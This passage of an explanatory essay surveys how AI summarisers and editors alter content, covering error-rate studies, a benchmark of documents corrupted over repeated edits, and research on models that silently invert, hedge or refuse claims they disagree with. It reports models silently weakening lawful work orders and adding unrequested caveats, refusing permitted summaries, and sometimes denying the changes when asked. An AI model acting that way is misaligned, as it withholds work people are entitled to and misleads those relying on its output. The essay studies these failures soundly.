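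A patient who wants to know whether the authors consider the matter settled needs only the first two answers, so either rewording will do. A charity deciding whether to fund a larger trial also needs the third. "Admit" is unsuitable for the charity, because people normally use it for things they accept as true, and the source gives only the authors' opinion. It is also unsuitable for a journalist writing about how open the authors were. "Call for" suits both the charity and the journalist, but it would mislead a campaigner looking for researchers who are demanding a new trial.

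Neither rewording is safe for every purpose, roughly as Alpert would predict. But the table also shows which word caused each failure and which question got a wrong answer as a result. This helps an editor much more than a general warning that the meaning has changed, because the editor can replace "admit" with "say" and compare the answers again.

The harder problem is that texts can be reused for new purposes. A charity making a funding decision, for example, may quote a summary that was written for patients. A tool's designers can't anticipate every use, so the tool needs a default list of things to protect. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), a study of programs that predict whether a scientific paper will be accepted, used such a list to try to limit a model to changing how papers were presented. The model was told to keep every number, citation, factual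 statement and attribution, and to leave hedges and words such as "first" and "significantly" exactly as written. It could change other wording, transitions, emphasis and the order of sentences within a paragraph.

These instructions would forbid many of the faults described above, including the lost "perhaps" in the essay on self-driving cars. The paper points out that they do not guarantee a compliant result, so somebody still has to check. They also leave the model free to change transitions and emphasis, which makes sense in a study of presentation but could let a model add "although" and "only" to the notes on the drug trial. A tool that must not add information would have to restrict those words as well. The author of a personal story might also want to protect contractions, pronouns and the stated reasons for what happened, even though losing them would add no information.

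## How often summaries and long editing jobs alter content

The importance of the dispute over rewording depends on how often models change something important. Published rates of unfaithful summaries range from about 3% to 83%. Some of that range reflects differences in model quality, but much of it comes from how researchers count unfaithful summaries.

### Why published rates differ

*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models on summarising news articles and chat dialogues. GPT-4o then marked every part of a summary that was inconsistent with its source. The table shows results for the largest and smallest models.

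| Model | Sources | Summaries with a marked stretch | Marked tokens within those summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 17% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | BBC articles | 25% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | Chat dialogues | 30% | 23% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 64% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | BBC articles | 70% | 20% |
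| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | Chat dialogues | 83% | 43% |

In the first row, GPT-4o marked 8% of the tokens in 17% of the summaries, so the headline figure could be 17% of summaries or about 1.4% of all tokens. Someone who wants to rely on a summary without checking it needs the first figure, while an editor who plans to correct the summaries may care more about the second.

Even a few wrong words in a summary can seriously mislead a reader. In one dialogue, Pam asks Robert to pick up some balloons, and he agrees and tells her to text him the shop's address. A model summarized this as Robert agreeing to help "by providing the address of the store", so a reader would expect the address from him instead of Pam.

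Longer outputs give a model more chances to make mistakes. If each sentence has an independent 2% chance of containing an addition, the chance of at least one in a text of n sentences is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 10% for a five-sentence summary and 33% for a 20-sentence report.

Harder sources also raise the rate. Vectara, which sells tools for detecting unsupported text, runs a public leaderboard of how often models add content to summaries. When it replaced its original test of 1,000 articles with one of more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens, the rates rose sharply. In the new test, models did worse on longer articles and on complex ones, such as a reference manual for an electronic device.

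Results also depend on which model judges the summaries. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared labels from several model judges with those of a person who labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, produced labels that differed from the person's on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on which collection the summaries came from. Llama-3.1-8B's labels differed on up to 29%.

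Errors of that size can swamp a low true rate. If a share r of sentences contain additions, and the judge mislabels a share e of both sound and faulty sentences, the rate it reports is

r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e.

If the true rate of altered content is 2% and the judge is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, the measured rate would be 11.6%, nearly six times the true rate. Comparisons between models may still be valid if the judge's errors affect every model equally, but checkers tend to reject faithful paraphrases, so models that paraphrase more will look worse.

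Studies also define errors differently. Some labelling schemes treat "benign" additions separately, meaning information that is missing from the source but that world knowledge supports and readers may welcome. A rule against additions would forbid these too, so a study that excludes them understates how often a model breaks the rule. Counting omissions as errors overstates how often this happens, because the rule allows omissions.

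### General summaries

Katwe and colleagues report that a 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues found hallucinated content in over 30% of summaries generated by early neural systems. Those systems predate today's assistants, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

Vectara tests newer models on its leaderboard with a prompt that closely resembles a rule against additions. The prompt instructs the model to use only the information in the passage, not to infer anything, and not to use its internal knowledge. The summary may be at most a fifth as long as the original. Vectara's own detector then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and summaries that score below 0.5 are counted as hallucinated.

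When Vectara launched the new version, shortly after the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the lowest rate was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Oddly, a small, cheap model did much better than far more capable ones. The stronger models may have drawn more inferences, which the prompt forbids, or they may have paraphrased more, which could have misled the detector. The rates alone don't show which happened, and only the first would be a fault in the summaries.

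The leaderboard also leaves out articles that a model declines to summarise. Suppose a model would add content to 10 of 100 summaries, but refuses five of those ten articles. Its rate falls from 10% to 5.3% (5 of 95), though its summaries are no better. Vectara publishes each model's answer rate for this reason and restricted its list of the top 25 models to those that answered at least 95% of the time, a threshold the model in this example would still meet.

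*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which describes work at Vectara, reports that trained detectors and model judges still have trouble identifying hallucinations accurately. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) presents a judge that first reads other models' responses to the same source, with the errors already marked by people. This judge agreed with human labels much more often than the detectors did.

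The models in Vectara's launch results are all at least a year old, and newer ones may well do better. But Flash-Lite's lead suggests that greater general ability alone does not lower a model's score on this task.

### Clinical and scientific summaries

Models that summarize clinical notes are prone to filling gaps with medical knowledge. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) lists inferred diagnoses, treatments and patient attributes among the typical additions. For example, a model might read that a patient takes metformin and write that the patient has diabetes, although doctors also prescribe metformin for other conditions. The notes are also hard to summarize because they contain copied sections, fragmented timelines and shorthand that varies between hospitals.

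Small models do poorly on such material. In Yan and colleagues' test of ClinTrace, 38% of the sentences from a model with medical training lacked full support in the dialogue or report. The share of summaries with at least one such sentence would usually be higher.

*Faithful by Design* (2026) examined summaries of clinical trials that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for several kinds of reader. One person scored 51 of them on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The summaries scored worst on unsupported claims, with an average of 1.55. If all scores were whole numbers, at most 14 summaries can have scored 3 on this aspect, so at least 37 (73%) were not fully faithful. Some of the additions may have been helpful explanations for patients, but the problem appeared in summaries for every audience. A second annotator might have been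 more lenient.

Summaries of research often drop the limits on a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Even when asked for accuracy, most of the models gave broader conclusions than the originals. The three worst, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

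Dropping a limit from a claim counts as an addition, even though it only removes words, because the source does not support the broader claim that remains. A checker that only looks for new names and numbers would miss it.

### Human-written summaries

People also write unfaithful summaries, so a model's error rate is more informative when compared with a human one. In one of the few direct comparisons, Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times higher in models' summaries than in human ones. The rates differ by less than the odds. If 20% of the human summaries overgeneralised, for example, that ratio would mean about 55% of the models' summaries did.

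Human writers look worse in studies of news summaries. Katwe and colleagues found that 39% of the words in a sample of the BBC's one-sentence summaries did not come from the article, compared with 17% for CNN and the Daily Mail. A faithful paraphrase also uses new words, so these are not error rates. But Maynez and colleagues had already noticed that the BBC's summaries often contained true information missing from the articles. Huang and colleagues cite research in which people generally preferred models' summaries to the human-written ones in standard collections, and often rated the human ones poorly for consistency.

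The BBC's journalists knew more about their stories than the articles contained, and nobody had asked them to leave that knowledge out. A fair comparison would give people and models the same source and the same instruction to add nothing. Until somebody runs one on a large scale, it remains unclear how far a 10% rate exceeds a careful person's rate.

### A test of long editing jobs

A summary leaves its source intact, so a reader can go back to the original. When an assistant edits a document repeatedly, each edit starts from the previous version, and an early mistake can survive unnoticed. Laban, Schnabel and Neville measured this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) using DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation.

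The test uses edits that a second instruction can reverse. In one example, a model splits a charity's accounts into a separate file for each expense category. In a fresh session, it merges those files back into one list in date order. A perfect editor would recover the original exactly, so the researchers didn't need to write a correct answer for each edit. The main experiment had each of 19 models complete ten round trips per document, for a total of 20 interactions. The documents were 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and the model also received related files that it did not need.

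The researchers wrote a parser for each domain to compare the final version with the original. The recipe parser extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms does not.

General measures of similarity missed much of this damage. Laban and colleagues compared several of them with their parsers' scores on a sample of 9,851 edited documents. The best was GPT-5.4 acting as a judge, but on documents close to their original length, its scores had a correlation of only 0.47 with the parsers', so they explained less than a quarter of the variation. Model judges and embeddings tended to score damaged documents too highly, while measures of shared wording penalised harmless changes.

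Parsers also make mistakes. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), which tests edits to Office documents, reports that one automatic check rejected an exact, approved value because the reference answer was rounded. Laban and colleagues tested their parsers by removing parts of documents and confirming that the scores fell in proportion, but expect some small errors to remain.

Models could also get a high score by leaving the document unedited, since it would then match the original. GPT-5.4 reviewed 12,409 individual edits and judged that the models had at least partly attempted 93.8% of them. In 16.7%, the model had attempted only part of the task. Partial edits are probably easier to reverse, so the scores may slightly overstate the models' ability.

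### What the models lost

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average after 20 interactions, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50%. The table shows six of these models. Its last column gives what the score would be if every round trip preserved the same share of the remaining content as the first.

| Model | Score after one round trip | Score after ten | Prediction for ten |
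|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | Under 1% |

Python files were the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved them almost perfectly. Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a domain if it scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in 11 of the 52 domains. The models generally did better with repetitive, structured files than with ordinary prose. In single round trips by GPT-5.2, science and engineering files averaged 97.3%, compared with 89.9% for everyday documents. This is a problem for a rule against additions, because people most want help with rewording when they work on prose, and programs are least able to check the result there.

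A point can be lost because an item was deleted or corrupted. Deleting an item, such as an ingredient, is an omission that the rule would allow. A corrupted item is still there but is wrong. Changing 200 grams to 800 grams breaks the rule because it adds a false amount as well as omitting the true one.

Stronger models mostly corrupted content instead of deleting it. Deletions accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If those shares hold across all domains, about 20 of the 27 points that Claude Opus 4.6 lost came from corruption. A user may notice that a document has shrunk, but has to read it closely to find a wrong quantity.

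The split is approximate because the researchers measured deletions by counting items before and after a round trip. If a model drops one ingredient and invents another, the count stays the same, so the method misses the deletion. A separate analysis that labelled individual failures gave a narrower range, with deletions making up 28% to 43% of failures across the models.

### How the errors compound

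Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% of the content after one round trip. If it had kept 96.8% of what remained on each later trip, 72% (0.968¹⁰) would have been left after ten. It actually kept 80.9%, and the other models in the table also kept more than the same calculation would predict for them, so errors accumulated more slowly than they would have at a constant rate.

One likely reason is that some documents lose far more content than others. Suppose that one document in ten loses 32% of its remaining content on every trip and the rest lose nothing. The average share of content left after one trip is 96.8%, the same as Gemini's, but after ten trips it is still 90%, because nine in ten documents remain intact. Gemini's result lies between this extreme and an even spread of losses.

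The pattern of failures fits this explanation. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a drop of at least ten points in a single round trip, and these failures caused 86% of Gemini's total loss. The first trip produced one in 6.5% of runs. If every run had faced that same risk on every trip, 49% would have had at least one critical failure after ten trips, but 38% did. The average score of 80.9% therefore describes few documents well, because most runs had no critical failure and some went badly wrong.

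Documents also deteriorate more slowly when edits are repeated. Most documents in the main experiment had fewer than ten different edits, so later round trips reused some of them. In a smaller experiment, GPT-5.4 scored 87.1% after making and reversing the same edit ten times, but 66.9% when the edits varied. Laban and colleagues suspect that the main scores would have been lower with ten different edits per document.

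Even with slower compounding, long jobs need very high accuracy at each step. Under the simple calculation, a model must preserve 99.8% of the content on each round trip to have 98% left after ten. Of the four models tested to 100 interactions, the best, GPT-5.4, fell below 60% with no sign of levelling off.

Scores were lower when documents were longer or irrelevant files were included. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens but 59.9% on those of about 10,000. Removing the irrelevant files raised its score in the main test from 71.5% to 77.8%. A user can therefore reduce the damage by giving the model only the part of the document that needs work.

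### Tools and production systems

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, so the models could change only the necessary lines instead of rewriting the whole file. All four did worse with the tools, by an average of six points after 20 interactions, although GPT-5.4 lost only three. The models often used the tools to write out whole files anyway. GPT-5.4 ran code for 45% of its edits and GPT-4.1 for only 10%.

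This experiment shows that tools don't help much when targeted edits are optional. It doesn't test a system that requires them. If ordinary code copied every line outside a selected passage, those lines could not change, just as a tool that prints sentences by number can't add a new one. This would work better for correcting one entry in the accounts than for reorganising all of them, and reorganising was among the harder tasks in DELEGATE-52.

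Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published to clarify the paper's claims after it attracted attention, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps and much simpler tools than those in commercial products. It states that production systems can reduce the errors by verifying results, coordinating the steps and using domain-specific software. It also restates the main results as a loss of roughly 19% to 34% for strong models, and less than 1% on average for Python.

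The clarification is reasonable, but it includes no measurements of how much a production system helps. Code often comes with tests to verify against, but for prose somebody has to specify what must stay the same. *The Last Mile Is the File* recommends treating the scope of an edit as a constraint and checking the protected content afterwards, though it presents this as an unvalidated idea.

Later models may also need less help. GPT-4o scored 14.7% on DELEGATE-52, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, scored 71.5%. If that trend has continued, the 25% loss overstates the damage the best models of late 2026 would do.

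### Newer models that change what they are told to write

Better copying would not prevent changes that come from a model's own preferences. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave each of 15 models 145 clear, lawful work orders, such as drafting negotiated payment terms or writing a personnel policy. The study counted how often a model silently weakened or altered the instructions instead of following them or giving its suggestions separately.

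| Model | Orders silently altered |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| All 13 models other than the two Claude models | 5.8% |

The gap was widest in personnel work, where the two Claude models altered 66.7% of the orders and the others altered 5.1%. These figures are for drafting and are not error rates for editing. Drafting requires new text, so a rule against additions would forbid much of it. But the agreed terms in an order serve as a source that the draft should match. If the parties have agreed on payment within 30 days and the draft reads "normally within 30 days", the model has added an exception the parties did not agree to.

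AlShikh also challenged the Claude models on 65 of these changes, over four turns of conversation. In 75.4% of cases, the model admitted that it had substituted its own judgement. In 20.0%, it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. A model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence of the cause, because the model may simply be agreeing with the accusation. But the large differences between models from the same period suggest that training affects how often a model overrides its instructions, and that more capable models will not necessarily do so less often.

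## Sources the model believes are false

The drafting models in AlShikh's study altered instructions that people had given them. A model can treat a source the same way if the source conflicts with what the model learned in training. Suppose the drug in the trial were a homeopathic remedy. Most of a model's training text would suggest that the remedy does nothing, but S1 would still state that 60 of the 100 adults who took it recovered within a week. "The remedy has no effect" may well be true, but the source does not support it. (That a model "believes" something is shorthand here for how it would answer a direct question.)

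### A test with matched documents

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often models change claims they disagree with. They built 940 pairs of documents. Each document presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study, and the two documents in a pair differ only in that claim. In one pair, for example, one document concludes that the Earth orbits the Sun and the other that the Sun orbits the Earth.

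In 386 pairs, the false claim is health or science misinformation or a stereotype about a group of people. Another 248 pairs cover mathematics and well-known facts. The remaining 306 pairs are controls that cover contested questions, such as immigration policy, where a model should have no firm view.

The researchers asked 22 models to summarise each document in one sentence. Some of the 22 were the same model at different stages of training. Another model then judged whether each summary reported the claim as written. The main measure is

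gap = faithful share (claims the model accepts) − faithful share (claims it rejects).

A model that simply summarises badly does badly on both halves of a pair, so its gap stays small.

All 22 models reported accepted claims faithfully more often than rejected ones, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was smallest for an early version of Tulu-3 8B, which faithfully reported only the accepted claim in 70 pairs and only the rejected claim in 35. It was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which faithfully reported 99.0% of accepted claims but only 66.7% of rejected ones. Across all the models, the gap averaged 30.7 points on misinformation and stereotypes, 16.8 on facts and mathematics, and about zero on contested questions.

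Larger models usually had larger gaps. Llama-3.1's gap was 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 with 70 billion. But after its first stage of training as an assistant, the 70-billion version of Tulu-3 had a slightly smaller gap than the 8-billion one.

### Hedges, labels and inversions

The table gives one example of each of three kinds of change.

| Change | Claim in the document | Model's summary |
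|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Nuclear energy is essential for addressing climate change | A "purportedly large-scale collaboration claims" to have confirmed this |
| Editorial label | The Rwandan genocide was an inevitable product of tribal hatred | The document imitates a scientific study to "falsely legitimize" this claim |
| Silent inversion | Same-sex parents raise psychologically damaged children | A study found "no evidence" that same-sex parenting causes psychological harm |

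A reader of either of the first two summaries still knows what the document claims, but a reader of the third would think the study supports the opposite conclusion and might even cite it for that.

Zahraei and colleagues also count a response as unfaithful if it refuses the task, attaches a correction to the summary, or describes the document as fiction or satire. A rule against additions would prohibit the corrections and descriptions but not a bare refusal, which omits everything and adds nothing. The next table shows what three models did with the 386 documents containing misinformation or stereotypes.

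| Model | Reported the claim as written | Silently inverted it | Refused | Changed it in another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.0% | 1.3% | 46.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 14.5% | 1.3% | 23.8% |
| Tulu-3 70B, after preference training | 36.3% | 46.9% | 0.0% | 16.8% |

Claude and this version of Tulu-3 have almost the same overall gap (32.3 and 31.2 points), but users would usually notice that something had gone wrong with Claude and usually miss it with Tulu-3.

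The hedging category is also very broad. The judge's instructions list "according to the document" and "the passage states" as hedges, but these phrases only attribute the claim, which a good summary of S4 has to do. Some of the summaries that the study counts as unfaithful therefore add nothing to the source.

### Which stage of training widens the gap

Developers turn a text-predicting model into an assistant in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to favour the preferred answer in each pair. A final stage may reward answers that a program can verify, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Zahraei and colleagues measured the gap after each stage for four models.

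| Model | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during DPO in every case, and the final stage did little to reduce it. The changes also became harder to notice. On misinformation and stereotypes, DPO raised Tulu-3 70B's rate of silent inversion from 6.2% to 46.9%, while hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

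Safety training is a plausible cause of the gap, since it teaches models not to spread harmful claims. To test this, the researchers trained 8-billion-parameter models with and without the safety examples. Measured after DPO, leaving those examples out reduced the gap on misinformation and stereotypes from 40.4 points to 32.9, but raised the gap on facts and mathematics from 20.8 to 25.0. The paper calls safety training a primary driver of the gap on sensitive topics, though about four-fifths of that gap remained without it.

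A general preference for true statements may explain some of the rest. The researchers tested Tulu 3's reward model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer, on pairs of faithful and unfaithful answers. It scored the faithful answer higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions, but in only 50.0% on health misinformation and 23.1% on well-known facts. Training on such scores would push a model towards correcting a document's errors about well-known facts.

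### Reasoning first, judging support and copying

Many assistants now write out their reasoning before they answer. Asking models to do this before summarizing widened the gap between accepted and rejected claims for 17 of the 22 models, and Llama-3.1 70B's gap rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Claude's gap hardly changed, but only because its summaries became much less faithful for both kinds of claim. It faithfully reported 42.4% of the claims it accepts and 10.3% of those it rejects. Claude often argued in its reasoning that the document was misinformation, then described it in the summary as fabricated or satirical.

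Reasoning had the opposite effect on 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. The average share of unfaithful summaries fell from 40.9% to 30.5%, and all seven models improved. Silent inversion almost vanished, with two cases in 4,592 responses, and hedging became the most common fault. The posts averaged only 38 words and were less emphatic than the artificial documents. "The author claims" is often a fair description of a Reddit post, so these rates may overstate the problem. The posts had no true counterparts, so nobody can tell how often the models changed a claim because it was false.

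The researchers also asked models whether each document supported its own claim, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer was always "supports", but the gap on misinformation and stereotypes averaged 33.0 points across 19 models with downloadable weights, and Claude's overall gap was 37.2. A tool that uses a model to check summaries could therefore approve an inverted summary and reject a faithful one if the checker misreads a false claim the same way the writer did.

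Copying was safer for most models. When told to extract the conclusion in the document's own words, GPT-4o had a gap of 9.0 points, and no model with downloadable weights exceeded 12.1. But Claude's gap was 45.4 points, the largest in the study. Printing source sentences by number would prevent the model from inverting their wording, but the model could still refuse or choose a different sentence.

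### How far these results apply

The main documents are artificial and make false claims look scientifically well supported, so the size of the gap can't be taken as an estimate for everyday use. A model judge assigned the labels. Five people checked 100 of them, and their majority verdict on whether a summary was faithful matched the judge's every time, but all 100 summaries came from one model. Newer models have also replaced those tested. The researchers tried Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on the tasks other than summarising, but got empty or unusable responses.

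*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) found a far smaller effect with more ordinary errors. Nine models turned short lists of facts from Czech and Slovak Wikipedia into sentences. The researchers made false versions of the lists by swapping in other names, places and dates. False facts lowered the average faithfulness score by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, as if about one output in 80 had fallen from 5 to 1 and the rest had stayed the same.

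The measured drop depended heavily on the judge. With a different model judge, which agreed less well with people, the drop was 0.18. Even the better judge was more generous than people on true inputs, and this gap was larger than the difference it measured.

The two studies can be reconciled, because a model is unlikely to correct an error it doesn't recognise. The Czech and Slovak facts were mostly harmless and obscure, and even the best model correctly classified a list as true, false or fictional only 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When a model did recognise an error, it sometimes overrode the source. Given a list that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year. The risk therefore seems to be concentrated in documents that contradict facts a model can reliably recall, especially on sensitive subjects.

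### Whether an assistant should correct its source

The correct response depends partly on the request. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives the example of a document that names the wrong director for a film. If someone asks for an answer based on the document, the model should give the name that appears there, and if they ask what the model knows, it should give the real director's name. Zahraei and colleagues similarly want exact reporting when someone asks what a document claims, but not when someone asks whether to drink bleach.

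On one view, an assistant asked to summarise should never correct the source. Even a true correction adds information, and a silent one also keeps the reader from judging the source. Suppose a leaflet tells parents to put babies to sleep on their stomachs, which raises the risk of sudden infant death. If a summary silently changes "stomachs" to "backs", a clinic deciding whether to hand out the leaflet might think it reliable and approve it.

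The model may also be wrong. When Claude reasoned first, it failed to report more than half of the claims it was supposed to agree with. A tool that corrects whatever looks implausible could suppress a surprising but sound result, which is often the most important part of a research paper. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) warns that correcting a news summary too aggressively can change the original report's emphasis or interpretation.

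The opposing argument is that a parent who pastes the leaflet into an assistant probably wants to know how to look after a baby. A neutral one-sentence summary repeats the dangerous advice and drops details, such as missing references or an odd publisher, that might have made the parent suspicious. Few people who ask for a summary say whether they want to study the document or act on it.

Claude's behaviour also looks better when its summaries are judged by factual accuracy. Some of them correctly called the test documents fabricated, since the researchers had made them up, although this was unfaithful to the documents because it added a claim they didn't contain. A strict rule against additions would have kept Claude from telling readers the most useful thing about those documents.

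Silent correction is hard to defend from either position. The parent would get the right advice about sleep but might go on trusting the leaflet, including any other bad advice in it. Hedging is not much better, because it changes the claim without clearly telling the reader that the claim is false. In a study of a related problem, *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), 300 English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's replies to students who had repeated them. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. Indirect wording, such as calling a claim an oversimplification, did not. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that mixed affirmation with indirect criticism significantly changed the ratings.

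### A separate, labelled note

An assistant can satisfy much of both positions by reporting the claim as written and then adding a separate, labelled comment. One model summarised a document claiming that the MMR vaccine causes autism, then added in brackets, "Note: this contradicts established scientific evidence." Zahraei and colleagues count such summaries as faithful. This is not entirely consistent, because the summary used the verb "claims", which their judge is instructed to treat as a hedge when no note follows.

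The note is still an addition, so a tool that forbids additions would have to treat it as a second output. A checker could then compare only the summary with the source, and a reader who wants only the document's content could skip the note. Alpert's writing policy similarly lets engineers quote a model's text that they do not stand behind if they clearly mark it as the model's.

A note has to be blunt to work. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, English speakers rated the false statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, and German speakers 43.8%, even when the reply explicitly refuted it. The criticism typically filled two or three lines of a reply that averaged 47, so a note directly under a one-sentence summary might work better, but the experiment did not test summaries.

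Notes can also be wrong. When the same researchers made models begin their replies with "Wait a minute", the models challenged more false statements but also some true ones. A mistaken note does less damage than a mistaken correction because it leaves the summary intact.

Most of the models tested almost never wrote such notes unprompted, though Gemma-3 27B did so for 24.4% of the documents with misinformation or stereotypes. A strict instruction can suppress the notes. When Zahraei and colleagues told models to report only what the document stated and to add no "knowledge, opinion, or judgment", Gemma-3 12B stopped writing notes on the 282 documents containing stereotypes, and its faithfulness in that category fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

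Leaving out the notes alone would not have changed the model's score, because a faithful summary counts with or without one. The model must therefore have altered or refused many of the summaries. This suggests that a tool should give the model a separate place for objections instead of forbidding them, but the study did not test an instruction that provided one.

### Instructions and retraining

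The same instruction helped most of the 15 models that received it. The median improvement in faithfulness to rejected claims was 8.8 points. GPT-4o improved from 78.6% to 96.1%, which cut its gap from 20.5 points to 3.6. Claude improved less, from 66.7% to 75.5%. The paper reports that the instruction made five models worse, although for one of these, an early version of OLMo-3 7B, the overall score didn't change.

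Even GPT-4o did not always follow instructions to report only what a document stated. One document claimed that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose, but GPT-4o wrote that the study had found evidence "refuting" the claim.

Instructions have had mixed results elsewhere too. Kochelka and colleagues instructed their models to treat every supplied fact as authoritative, and the average score changed by only 0.01. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1 8B refused to translate some posts it treated as offensive, and that it refused more often when given guidelines to preserve profanity.

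Developers with access to a model's internal values can intervene more directly. Zahraei and colleagues found a pattern in Gemma-3 27B's internal values that differed between true and false versions of the same document. Shifting the values along this pattern raised faithfulness from 76% to 93% on 100 documents. In a smaller test, the benefit collapsed when the shift was about twice the best strength.

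They also changed the training data. Starting from the fine-tuned version of Tulu-3 8B, they repeated DPO with 1,119 new pairs. The preferred answer in each pair was a faithful summary of a claim the model rejects. The resulting model had a gap of 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the standard version, and it reported 86.7% of rejected claims faithfully, up from 74.1%.

That halves the gap, but the fine-tuned version had a gap of only 6.3 points before any preference training. The new pairs therefore avoided most of the harm that standard DPO does to faithfulness, but they did not improve on the fine-tuned version. The researchers did not test whether the retrained model had become less capable or less safe.

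## How a text can mislead without added statements

A model that reports every claim as written still chooses which claims to report. Suppose the maker of the drug in the trial runs a summarising tool on its website and has told the model to make the drug look good. The tool prints only S1: "Of 100 adults given the drug, 60 recovered within a week." This sentence would pass an entailment check, and a link to the source would lead to an identical sentence, but readers who never see S2 will probably overrate the drug.

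How well a rule against additions protects readers therefore depends on who chooses the sentences and why. The aim needn't be commercial. A model that hedges or inverts claims it disputes could instead omit them without breaking the rule. Selection can also mislead unintentionally.

### Faults in summaries made of copied text

In *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022), Zhang and colleagues measured how often copied text misleads by accident. They took 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and collected summaries of each from 16 extractive programs, which copy sentences or parts of sentences. They kept the copied text in its original order. Two people labelled each of the 1,600 summaries for five types of fault.

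| Fault | Meaning | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "that" or "he" refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference | Such a word has no clear reference | 15.4% |
| Incorrect discourse | A linking word or a fragment attaches to the wrong neighbour | 1.1% |
| Incomplete discourse | A linking word or a fragment lacks the neighbour it needs | 10.7% |
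| Other misleading information | The selection gives a wrong impression in some other way | 4.9% |

Overall, 30.3% of the summaries had at least one fault. One placed "More than 200 climbers have died" just before "to clean up the trash", which suggested that the climbers had died collecting rubbish on Mount Everest, when they had died trying to reach the top. Another could mislead readers into thinking that football players and wrestlers had won a steak-eating contest.

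Only the two "incorrect" types produce claims that the source does not support. They affected at most 81 of the 484 faulty summaries, so at least 403 (83%) would have passed even a perfect entailment checker.

The last type, misleading selection, matters most for a model with an aim, and it was also the hardest to identify. At least one annotator called 149 summaries misleading, but both agreed on only 79, and the published rate counts only those. Zhang and colleagues built a program to detect all five types. Its test for incomplete discourse had a correlation of 0.61 with the human labels, but for its test for misleading selection, which compares the average sentiment of the summary and the source, the correlation was only 0.14.

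These programs are old and were not trying to mislead, so the 4.9% rate covers only accidental cases in news summaries. A capable model that was trying to mislead could presumably do so far more often.

### Framing and position in model summaries

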